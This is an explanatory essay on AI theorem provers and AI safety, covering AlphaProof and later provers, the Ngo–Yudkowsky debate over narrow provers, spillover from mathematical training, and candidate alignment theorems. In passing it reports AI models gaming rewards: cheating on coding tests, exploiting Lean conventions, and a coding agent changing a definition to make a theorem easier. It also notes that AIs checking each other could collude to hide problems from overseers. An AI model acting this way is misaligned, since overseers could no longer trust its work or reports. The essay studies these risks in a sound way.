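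He didn't expect an AI to develop abilities that its training didn't reward. Running a company, for example, takes memory and motivation that last for months. An AI trained on problems that take hours or days might become very good at them and still lose track of what it was doing after a month. He saw GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as an early sign of this, because it could do various reasoning tasks without pursuing much of anything.

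Yudkowsky argues that proving a theorem resembles getting something done in the world. A prover searches a huge space for something that scores well, and sets itself smaller theorems to prove on the way. Acting in the world also involves searching, for actions with a good predicted result, and setting smaller aims on the way. The human brain evolved to chip stone handaxes and deal with other people, yet it can also prove theorems, so the two kinds of task must have a lot in common. If training on proofs happens to produce what they have in common, the AI could be put to other uses with little extra work.

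He compared this to building a system that drives red cars. Any system that drives red cars very well can also drive blue ones, because the skill doesn't depend on the paint. It may never drive a blue car, but it could if something directed it to.

The comparison with driving assumes part of what it is meant to show. Unlike colour in driving, subject matter makes some difference to reasoning, since deceiving people takes knowledge of them that a library of theorems barely supplies. The argument is stronger for general skills that a system might carry from one subject to another, such as breaking a goal into parts or noticing that an approach has failed.

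Yudkowsky also conceded that his view of intelligence did not rule out a "shallow mind" that proves one hard theorem, such as the abc conjecture about the prime factors of a, b and c when a + b = c. It would memorise an enormous number of fairly simple patterns through self-play, and its wide memory and deep search would make up for its lack of abstraction. A program like AlphaZero's could direct the search without having any model of itself. He thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman formal prover of this kind, without agency, than to get other valuable work safely out of an AI.

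Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought a narrow prover was possible, meaning one trained on formal mathematics and little else. They disagreed about how good at mathematics it could become. Ngo had in mind a system that understands mathematics better than people do but understands little about anything else. If he was right, developers should be able to push such a system to the research frontier while its other abilities lag far behind. On Yudkowsky's view, specialised provers should do well up to some level of difficulty and then need broad reasoning to go further, and improvement in mathematics should come with improvement on unrelated tasks. Goals are much harder to measure than abilities, and the evidence since 2021 is mostly about abilities.

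### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is the system closest to Yudkowsky's shallow mind. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pre-trained language model joined to the AlphaZero algorithm. DeepMind first adapted Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million informal problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements by searching over possible proof steps. It trained on the proofs that Lean verified, and worked through millions of formal problems over weeks.

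In searches of this type the language model suggests steps, and a fixed rule decides which one to explore. In AlphaZero's version, from a position s the program picks the step a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here Q is the step's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried that step, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. The network gave one step a probability of 0.6, and the program has tried it 80 times with an average result of 0.1, so its score is about 0.17. Another step has the same average result and a probability of only 0.05, but the program has tried it just twice, so its score is about 0.27 and the program tries it next. The search can therefore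 recover when the network's initial estimate is wrong, but this takes a great many tries.

DeepMind entered AlphaProof in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, alongside AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. People translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems needed up to three days for some problems. During the contest, AlphaProof kept training on its own variations of the problems.

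AlphaProof's search took a lot of computation. DeepMind published the system's methods in *Nature* in November 2025. A month later, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from the rival team ByteDance Seed AI4Math, put AlphaProof's compute use at about 500 TPU-days per problem, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for sixteen months. With that much computation, AlphaProof solved 56% of PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from an American contest for undergraduates.

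AlphaProof has a narrow use, since it takes in Lean statements and outputs Lean proofs. Its development was broader, because it was built from a pre-trained language model and Gemini supplied its exercises. For safety, how the system is used matters more than how it was developed. A developer could use a general model to prepare the exercises, switch it off, and run only the prover. The pre-trained language model is harder to separate out, because the prover may retain whatever that model learned from its original text.

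### General models catch up and pass

In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 points on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for gold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for Olympiad problems. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without internet access, code or mathematical software, and three former medallists graded them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, another general model, got the same score with official certification, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Two systems that write Lean proofs, Harmonic's Aristotle and the first version of ByteDance's Seed-Prover, also scored high enough for gold.

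Specialised provers kept up at Olympiad level but mostly not in research. Liu's chronology of the notable results of 2026 consists almost entirely of work by general models. In July Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a polynomial map can be undone whenever a certain determinant built from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. His map acts on three complex variables and has degree 7. Within a day, others checked it in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. In August he and two colleagues, again with Claude, announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which had been the smallest unsolved size since 2005. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.

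General models also produced the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. They found the arguments and wrote the Lean code. Liu lists one more such claim from November, in which Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge say the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but when Liu wrote, nobody had independently checked it and its numerical part was unreleased.

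AlphaProof became a tool for a general model. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a later DeepMind agent that keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files with some steps left as `sorry`. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches and can call AlphaProof on a single missing step. Gemini plans the proof and AlphaProof fills the gaps, much as the `omega` tactic does for a human author, though AlphaProof can fill far larger gaps.

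A specialised system also lost one direct comparison. *LeanMarathon* (2026) tested software that organises AI agents for long translations into Lean. The agents formalised seven theorems from two research papers, with the largest job taking 14,592 lines. Aristotle, the specialised system, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The software's developers ran the comparison themselves on only two papers, and turning long written arguments into Lean depends on reading as well as proving. Still, most of the mathematics worth proving exists only in prose, so a prover that can't read prose well cannot build on it.

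General models find more solutions, but they also write many wrong proofs that look right. *LeanMarathon* mentions a DeepMind survey of Erdős problems in which only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions, all written in ordinary language, were "meaningfully correct". A kernel can reject wrong proofs with little computation.

Coherence over time, which Ngo expected provers to lack, has also turned out to help in research mathematics. Liu helped to build Danus, a group of AI agents that share a growing record of facts they have verified. Running on GPT-5.5, Danus took about five days to solve a combinatorics problem on which GPT-5.5 Pro alone had made no progress. Its successor Pharos, running on GPT-6 Astra, worked alone for 20 hours and found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in algebraic geometry. Astra without Pharos had failed even with an expert's guidance. Some of this persistence comes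 from the shared record rather than the model, so these results don't settle what the model has learned. But a hard theorem can take days of work, so a developer who wants to prove one has a strong reason to build a system that can stay on course that long.

### What specialised provers are made of

The specialised provers that kept pace in 2025 also drew heavily on general language models. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that starts from a pre-trained large language model. Harmonic trained it by reinforcement learning on Lean proofs found by its own search. The search resembles AlphaZero's, but it also handles steps that leave several goals, such as a split into cases. Such a step succeeds only if the program proves every goal, so the program picks the most promising step and then works on the hardest goal that step leaves.

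Around the search sits a second procedure that works mainly in ordinary language:

1. A language model writes an informal proof of the target theorem.
2. It breaks the proof into lemmas, small theorems that build on one another.
3. It translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages.
4. The search tries to prove each lemma and then the target.
5. If the target remains unproved, the model sees which lemmas succeeded and revises the list.

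Yudkowsky had said that mathematicians constantly pursue smaller theorems as goals on the way to larger ones. Here a language model chooses those goals in English, and the search program tries to prove them.

Aristotle's training suggests that informal reasoning in English helps it search for formal proofs, as Harmonic concluded. Aristotle reasons in text before each step and writes informal comments among its Lean code. Early in training, Harmonic had to force it to write the comments. Later, reinforcement learning alone kept them throughout the code, even though Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof.

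Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance released in December 2025, uses three models. The first, which began as the general model Doubao-Seed-1.6, writes proofs in ordinary language. The second turns those proofs into Lean sketches made of lemmas, and the third proves the lemmas in Lean. On its own, the third model solved 54% of PutnamBench, 57% of a set of graduate-level problems and 10% of a set of problems at or above the level of doctoral exams. The whole system solved 88%, 80% and 33%. Some of that gain comes from extra search, because the whole system also splits problems repeatedly and makes separate attempts at every lemma. The proportional gain was by far the largest on the hardest set, which is roughly what we would expect if Yudkowsky is right. Even the third model reasons in ordinary language before it writes code.

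Such systems are very good at contests. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Axiom Math's AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest, while ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. Yet *Seed-Prover 1.5* raises the question of whether formal proving is still worth pursuing, since models now prove things so well in plain language with less compute. ByteDance argues that it is, because Lean's proof checks provide a reliable training signal.

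These companies also don't regard narrowness as a goal. In *Aristotle*, Harmonic writes that mathematical reasoning "has the potential to unlock a much broader set of reasoning abilities". That potential gives a company a reason to invest in mathematical reasoning, but the safety argument depends on those broader abilities not emerging.

### Does mathematical training improve other abilities?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured this kind of spillover in more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. They tested the models on mathematics, on other reasoning such as science and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation. Many models had improved greatly at mathematics but hardly at all elsewhere. The training method was a better predictor of spillover than the model's size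 or design. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved in other areas, while models trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at the conversational tasks.

Those models differed in many ways, so the team ran a controlled experiment on one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using a single set of mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned to imitate solutions by a larger model, from which the team had removed any with a wrong final answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

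| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

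To sum up such results, Huan and colleagues use a transferability index. They express each benchmark's gain as a fraction of its starting score, average the gains within each group of benchmarks, and compare the averages:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

An index above zero means some of the improvement carried over. The individual scores are more informative, because a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate the average. With reinforcement learning, the planning score rose by 511%, while the three other benchmarks in its group rose by 26% on average. Part of the planning gain probably came from the model learning to answer test questions properly, since a base model hasn't been trained to do so and the imitation copy made nearly the same gain.

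Even with that discount, training on mathematics alone made the model better at science and programming, possibly because it learned habits of reasoning that are useful in any subject. After reinforcement learning, the words whose use changed most were logical connectives such as "But" and "So", which introduce objections and conclusions. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations much less than imitation did, which may be why its other abilities survived.

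The results in the table give little reason to think that training a prover by imitation would keep it narrow. Imitation ruined the model's ability to converse and follow instructions and made it worse at programming, but its planning and science improved about as much as with reinforcement learning. Safety researchers would want nearly the opposite of a system that plans well and ignores instructions.

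The experiment did not test a network trained only on Lean, which is where the safety argument most needs evidence. Qwen3-14B-Base had already read a great deal of general text, so mathematical training may have drawn out abilities it had rather than created new ones. A Lean-only network would start with far fewer abilities to draw out. The experiment also rewarded correct final answers to problems in ordinary language.

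Axiom said that its technology, which had learned by analysing mathematical proofs, also scored highly on a standard test of verifying computer code, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). The article gives no scores. Even if the claim is true, the new skill is close to the old one, because verifying code means proving theorems about programs. A prover could do that without getting any better at dealing with people or running a project.

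### Does cheating carry over?

Spillover can affect behaviour as well as ability. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that a model learned to cheat on the rewards for coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Coding rewards are easy to cheat because they usually depend on a set of tests. A program can recognise the test cases and return stored answers, or stop early in a way the testing software counts as success.

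A model trained against a sound kernel would get no practice at passing off bad proofs as good ones, which is an advantage over most training. If the Anthropic result is typical, this may also protect the model's conduct outside mathematics.

Actual provers, however, are not always trained on the kernel's verdict alone. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that the model that proves lemmas is rewarded only on Lean's verdict, with +1 for a valid proof and −1 for anything else. The model that writes the sketches gets +1 only if Lean accepts the sketch's structure, the sketch has at least three lemmas, and a language model acting as judge gives it a score of 0.7 or more. A sketch could get a high score from that judge without being useful, which is the weakness that kernel checking was supposed to remove.

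A prover can also earn its reward by exploiting Lean's conventions, such as 1 − 2 = 0 for natural numbers, instead of doing the intended mathematics. ByteDance asks its judge to look for such cases. When Harmonic's data include an informal proof, it uses a judge to filter out formal proofs that don't match. Whether exploiting a convention teaches a model anything like dishonesty probably depends on what else it has learned. A general model can recognise that nobody wanted such a proof, but a narrow prover has no concept of what its developers wanted and would just be doing the task it was trained on.

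Anthropic's result therefore supports sound checking as a way to train, though a model that never cheated may still have learned the wrong goal.

### Methods that leave with the people who know them

Even if a developer built a prover with no dangerous abilities, the research could still speed up the development of other AI. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and several commenters discussed this risk after AlphaProof's Olympiad result in 2024. Kosoy had written that working on AI provers now looked to her like a good way to reduce the risk from AI, because they could greatly accelerate agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agents are. She was endorsing a hypothetical project, not DeepMind's work. The project would be run by people who cared about safety, and it would neither leak dangerous knowledge nor use its prover for other purposes.

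A commenter answered that the main danger lay in the methods. Researchers who learn to make a model prove theorems can use the same techniques to make general models reason better. When DeepMind announced AlphaProof, it also mentioned experiments with a plain-language reasoning system built on Gemini, which hints at this.

The discussion then turned to how well such methods would work outside mathematics, where nothing like Lean exists to produce unlimited reliable labels for training. One reply was that sufficiently good language models could label reasoning steps themselves, though less exactly than Lean does. Another point was that anyone who had built a groundbreaking prover would be extremely valuable to a team trying to make general models reason reliably.

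Later events mostly support the commenter. ByteDance's prover, one of the leading ones, now uses the proposed substitute for Lean, a language model that grades mathematical reasoning, to judge sketches. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the reinforcement learning system behind the 2025 Olympiad gold had also helped to train ChatGPT Agent and a model that took second place in a programming final by writing code for nearly ten hours. This shows the same training system producing both proofs and agents, though it is not quite a case of methods moving from a narrow prover to a general model, because OpenAI was building general models all along.

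Kosoy replied that a responsible project could withhold its techniques, keep its code closed, maintain good information security, and offer the prover only as a service or only to selected people. She said she did not consider Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, a responsible actor. The commenter answered that research on provers might need enormous amounts of computing, that it was unclear how to do it productively outside a large company, and that ideas developed inside one would probably spread.

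The compute AlphaProof needs makes that worry look serious. At 500 TPU-days per problem, an attempt at all of PutnamBench takes 330,000 TPU-days. But Axiom's example suggests that a project need not be inside a giant company. The Indian Express reported that in March 2026, when Axiom was a year old and had about 20 employees, it raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Axiom began with mathematics but was by then presenting code verification as the next frontier. A company that has to earn back such an investment can hardly restrict its prover to a few selected researchers.

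A secret project would have had more to leak in 2024, when provers were ahead of general models in mathematics. By late 2026 general models were producing the strongest results, so the project's methods would probably add less to what the large companies already knew. Kosoy's precautions would therefore protect less, though they would burden the project little.

### Impossible, uncompetitive or untested?

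Nobody has shown that an AI must be broadly capable to become superhuman at proofs. AlphaProof reached Olympiad level using simple inputs and outputs and a great deal of search, which Yudkowsky had conceded a shallow system might do. The success of general models at research level is weaker evidence for needing breadth than it looks, because companies would have built those models anyway. They can sell a general model to millions of people for writing, programming and office work, and it gains mathematical ability as well. A narrow prover can earn money only from its proofs, so general models would have received nearly all the funding even if both approaches could reach the research frontier.

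By November 2026, though, narrow provers were losing ground to broader ones. Provers improved by reading ordinary mathematics, planning proofs in English and working in an organised way for long stretches, each of which makes a system less narrow. A laboratory that gave these up would have to accept weaker results or do much more search.

The strict version of Ngo's proposal remains open because AlphaProof, Aristotle and Seed-Prover all began with language models, as did Huan and colleagues. A fair test would train one prover from scratch on Lean's libraries and program-generated statements, and train another from a general language model using the same total compute. Researchers would then compare the two on hard theorems and on planning tasks restated in a formal language that the first prover could read. If Ngo is right, the first prover could keep up with the second on theorems while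 staying poor at planning. If Yudkowsky is right, it would either stall on the harder theorems or get better at planning as it got better at proofs.

Until someone runs such a test, the safety case for the strongest provers has to rest on the kernel, narrow outputs and confinement during the search, not on the provers being ignorant of everything else.

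## Which theorems would help make AI safe?

Even if developers can run a superhuman prover safely, someone has to tell it what to prove. In the Arbital dialogue, this is why Bob calls Alice's sealed box useless. When she suggests asking it about the Riemann Hypothesis, he replies that his group's mathematics doesn't depend on the answer. He speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which works on the theory of AI alignment. He says its researchers had rarely known exactly which theorem they wanted before they knew whether it was true, and the gap had never lasted more than about a week. If they had owned the box all along, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be "maybe a week or a month ahead", because most of their work was thinking up the theorems.

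### A function that picks the best action

MIRI held a series of written conversations in late 2021, including the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. In a question-and-answer thread about them, one questioner tried to name a useful theorem. Part of the alignment problem, known as inner alignment, is to get a trained AI to pursue the goal its developers trained it for, and not some other goal that happened to earn the same reward. The questioner thought this might be a mathematical problem, and suggested asking a prover to show that there is a function

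$$f : (A \to \mathbb{R}) \to A$$

with some safety property P. Here A is the set of available actions, and A → ℝ is the type of a function that gives every action a score. So f takes in a complete list of scores and returns one action. A chess program is roughly of this type, since it uses a way of scoring moves to choose a move. The property P might be that f never creates other optimizers, while it runs, that then work against the original goal. A constructive proof would supply both the function and the guarantee.

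One respondent tried out what P could be. The simplest version is that f always picks the action with the highest score. Mathematicians already have that function and call it argmax. In Lean, the theorem needs almost no proof:

```lean
theorem best_action {A : Type} [Finite A] [Nonempty A] :
    ∃ f : (A → ℝ) → A, ∀ (u : A → ℝ) (a : A), u a ≤ u (f u) :=
  ⟨fun u => (Finite.exists_max u).choose,
   fun u => (Finite.exists_max u).choose_spec⟩
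```

The proof uses Mathlib's theorem that a function on a finite, non-empty set has a largest value. The theorem doesn't help build an AI, because it shows that a best plan exists without giving a practical way to find it. A plan made of 100 yes-or-no decisions has 2^100 versions, about 10^30, and a computer that scored a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to score them all.

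The respondent then required f to find a reasonably good action with a fixed amount of computing. Proving this for a powerful AI would probably take longer than building one by other means. Even with such a proof, f works only if someone gives it the right scores, and getting those is most of the difficulty. To score an action, someone has to work out what it would cause and how good the result would be. Physicists don't yet have the final laws of the universe, and an AI would need a much coarser description than those laws anyway. Anyone who could do all this would have solved alignment and a good part of intelligence. The respondent concluded that a person who can define "aligned" in mathematics is nearly finished, and could describe how to build the system directly, without a prover.

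Another reply used the physical task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. The AI has to invent whatever technology it needs. Stating a theorem that the AI will do this requires a mathematical definition of a strawberry and, much harder, of not destroying the world. Someone who could state the theorem would have done "250% of the work" of aligning an AI.

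The questioner answered that the proposal was only meant to produce an AI that would definitely make the strawberries, even though it would almost certainly destroy the world in the process. As the questioner understood it, developers couldn't build even that in 2021. If they tried to train an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, its goal would be related to paperclips about as loosely as human desires are related to having the most descendants.

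This narrower aim avoids the strawberry objection, because installing a goal reliably is a separate problem from choosing a good one. But a theorem about f would not achieve it, because f is a function that a person writes down, and developers get their AI systems by training networks whose learned behavior nobody has written down. Achieving it would require a theorem that a given network, trained on given data, ends up pursuing a given goal.

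The first respondent also left open the possibility that some simple mathematical question might be central to a pivotal act, an action that by itself ends the danger of someone building a catastrophic AI. Nobody had proposed such a question, and few people seemed to be looking for one.

### How much of the work is proving?

Bob's estimate implies a value for p, the fraction of a field's working time that goes to proofs. A prover that made proofs instant would make the field move 1/(1 − p) times as fast. If that let the field finish ten years of research one month early, p would be about 1/120, or less than 1%. If p were a half, the prover would double the field's speed.

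A forum debate in 2026 was in effect about the size of p. It began with a post whose author expected AI to become a near-superhuman source of proofs soon, and wanted safety researchers to prepare to use it. Several commenters thought the bottleneck came earlier, when people turn vague concepts into mathematics. One pointed out that economists and physicists have very few precise mathematical problems whose solutions would excite them, and thought there were almost none that would help much with the dangers of AI. Another imagined an AI that is superhuman at everything in mathematics except inventing good concepts. This weakness would be hard to notice, because it would show up only in problems that the AI failed to solve and humans later solved.

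The post's author replied that proving things is part of how people find good definitions. Suppose a researcher defines an AI as harmless if it never leaves anyone worse off than if it had done nothing. A prover could quickly show that in any model where every action leaves somebody worse off, only an AI that does nothing meets the definition. The researcher could then drop the definition the same day, when they might otherwise have kept it for a year. The author expected the same benefit in other subjects, with game theorists working out equilibria in far more settings and moral philosophers testing what their theories imply.

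That reply seems right, and it makes p larger than Bob's account of MIRI suggests. Similarly, the physicists who assessed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof found the formal theorem too weak and wrote stronger tests, but they already had an official description of the problem to compare it with. A prover can derive an absurd consequence from a bad definition of "harmless", but a person still has to recognise it as absurd and think of a better definition. The post's author conceded that alignment mainly needs conceptual insight, and that some questions are too far from mathematics for a prover to help yet. The author gave breaking a neural network down into its working parts as one example of a question closer to mathematics.

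Provers can also wrongly change the definitions they are meant to test. A funding proposal, *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, suggests writing down the field's conjectures now so that a lot of AI computing can be used to prove them later. Its author had already seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The proposal therefore favours having people write the statements, at least when the statements are short compared with their proofs.

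### Proving how often a network is right

The most direct candidate is a theorem about a particular neural network. The obvious way to prove how often the network gives the right answer is to run it on every input, but this only works when there are few enough inputs. A network that picks the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, has 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. With 20 numbers, there are about 10^36 possible inputs, which is too many to try.

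A compact proof uses an explanation of how the network works to avoid most of those runs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this on networks trained to pick the largest of K numbers. The networks are tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, with a single attention layer. This layer gives each input number a weight and passes on mostly the number with the highest weight. The network can therefore solve the task by giving the largest number the most weight and copying it to the output. If a proof can compare numbers two at a time to show that the largest gets the most weight, that part needs only 64², or 4,096, comparisons, however long the list is.

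*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives the general form. For a network M with weights θ, an explanation E and a distribution of inputs D, researchers write a verifier program V such that

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[M_\theta(x)\ \text{is correct}\big] \;\ge\; V(\theta, E).$$

A verifier that always returns 0 satisfies this, so the aim is to get a bound close to the true accuracy with little computation. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network leads to shorter proofs. They could also grade an explanation of the network by how tight a bound it gives, since a wrong explanation gives a weak bound. But they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they learned nothing new about the networks from the proofs.

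"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies one main obstacle to better proofs, which it calls compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for all of a network's weights. The leftovers look like noise, and a proof has to assume they all push the answer in the wrong direction. Suppose there are 100 leftover terms, each of size 0.01. In the worst case they add up to 1, which may be enough to change the answer. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1. A large network has far more such terms, spread over many layers, which widens the gap between the worst case and the typical case.

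A theorem of this kind would guarantee a deployed network a minimum accuracy on the inputs in D. This is valuable for a component with a narrow job, such as reading a sensor, but much less useful for a chat assistant, because nobody has a formal definition of a correct answer or of the questions people will ask. Even a guarantee of 99% accuracy would allow catastrophic errors in the remaining 1%. *Evaluating Explanations* mentions later applications by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025, and treats the method mainly as a way of judging explanations. That seems to be its more realistic use for now, since researchers could grade explanations of parts of a large model without proving anything about the whole.

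### Estimating failures that tests never catch

Gross and colleagues suggested seeking guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, works on this. It looks for ways to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, using arguments that are usually reliable but are not proofs.

ARC wants to find failures too rare to appear in testing. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion requests, ten million tests have a 99% chance of missing it, yet it would happen about once a day in a service that answers a billion requests a day. *ARC's research agenda*, a 2026 critique, quotes ARC's Michael Winer, whose proposed rule for such cases is never to assume that unseen behaviour looks like observed behaviour.

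ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims to do better than running the model on random inputs. It is based on the matching sampling principle, which is described in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work. Under this principle, any quantity that people can estimate by random sampling should have an equally good or better estimate that uses the model's structure.

A single artificial neuron shows how this can work. Suppose it computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs from the standard bell curve. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, which can be calculated without running the neuron. An estimate from 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.3.

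Deeper layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve exactly. In a wide network they nearly do, since each neuron adds up many small contributions. An algorithm can track the small departures from one layer to the next. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method for estimating the average output of simple layered networks with random weights. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling, in theory and in practice.

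Random networks haven't learned anything, and a trained model is dangerous because of what it has learned. ARC also reports progress on trained networks with two layers. *AlgZoo* describes ARC's collection of trained models that nobody has yet interpreted, all of which have fewer than 1,500 parameters.

Rare events bring another difficulty. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a combination lock. Suppose one combination in a million opens it, so that the true probability is p = 10⁻⁶. Someone who does no work and guesses zero has a squared error of p². Someone who tries n random combinations has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n, which is smaller only if

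$$n > \frac{1-p}{p} = 999{,}999.$$

By this measure, a method can match sampling on very rare failures by always estimating zero, which would reassure developers for no reason. To be useful for safety, a method has to beat sampling by a wide margin on those failures.

ARC's programme offers many problems for a prover, because the size of a given algorithm's error on a given class of networks is an ordinary mathematical question. If researchers could extend the results to large trained models, developers could estimate how often a model would fail without waiting for failures. They would still have to supply a precise test for catastrophic outputs and specify which inputs to expect. *ARC's research agenda* describes the mathematics as strong in places but the benefit to safety as unclear, which seems fair while the results cover only random and very small networks.

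### Small theorems about goals, beliefs and cooperation

In *Math for AI safety* (September 2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine lists problems for colleagues with no background in AI safety. The table gives four of them and what an answer to each might allow.

| Question | What the theorem would state | What a developer might do with a general version |
|---|---|---|
| What goal does training produce? | The probability that a network learns a shortcut instead of the intended goal | Choose training data that makes the shortcut unlikely |
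| What does an AI believe? | How many experiments recover its model of cause and effect | Check an AI for dangerous mistakes about the world |
| Does a tool for reading networks find real concepts? | When the tool recovers the true ones, and when it merges two that occur together | Know when to trust the tool's output |
| When do AIs that read each other's code cooperate? | How long a proof each must be able to find | Judge whether two AIs could collude |

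The question about goals is a small version of the one the 2021 questioner needed answered. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right. When the coin was moved, the agent still went right. Levine reduces this to one dimension. A two-layer network learns to imitate perfect play, and the coin is in a random place in a small fraction ε of the training games. The problem is to find the probability that the network learns to go right wherever the coin is. Mathematicians have solved this for linear policies, the simplest kind, and the answer depends on how the game presents its inputs, not on the random starting weights. The problem is still open for ordinary networks, even with two neurons.

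The question about beliefs builds on a theorem of Richens and Everitt, which Levine explains with a medical example. An AI chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one can work. Researchers set the factor to 1 with probability α and watch which treatment the AI picks as α changes. Suppose treatment A can work only when the factor is 1, treatment B can work only when it is 0, and the AI switches from B to A at α = 1/3. The AI must consider the two equally promising at that point, so (1/3)a = (2/3)b, where a and b are the success rates it attributes to them when they can work. The AI therefore treats A as twice as effective as B. Repeating this procedure recovers an entire causal model if the AI does nearly as well as possible under every change the researchers make.

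The theorem assumes that researchers already know what the AI is trying to achieve. As Levine notes, they can't infer both its beliefs and its goals from its behaviour without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. This seriously limits the theorem's use in alignment, where the goal is usually what people are unsure about.

The question about cooperation comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem stuck, because each must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

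The two FairBots cooperate because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □φ for "φ has a proof". Löb's theorem is that if a system such as ordinary arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate itself, which makes φ true. Arithmetic can prove this about the two programs, so □φ → φ is a theorem. By Löb's theorem, φ is a theorem too, so both programs find the proof they were looking for.

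This cooperation may be bad for safety. Some plans for controlling AI systems have one check another's work, and two AIs that cooperate could hide problems from the people in charge. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to programs that have only partial information about each other. In its experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation. A developer might therefore limit what a supervising AI and the AI it supervises can learn about each other. But this suggestion relies on an analogy, because current models do not decide what to do by searching for formal proofs about another model's weights.

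### What AI systems had settled by late 2026

The clearest case of an AI system settling something for safety researchers is the correction of a version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch published in 2019. A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Critch's version covers programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. In 2026 Levine asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check his draft list of open problems, and it found a gap in Critch's proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions in July. Duclaux and colleagues then proved a version in Lean, so this part of the theory now has a machine-checked foundation. Nobody yet has an explicit figure for how long the proofs must be before two such programs cooperate.

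Duclaux and colleagues, who acknowledge using generative AI tools in their work, also answered a question that Critch and two co-authors left open in 2022. The question was about a match between DupocBot, a FairBot with a limit on proof length, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Developers can't yet apply either advance to a model.

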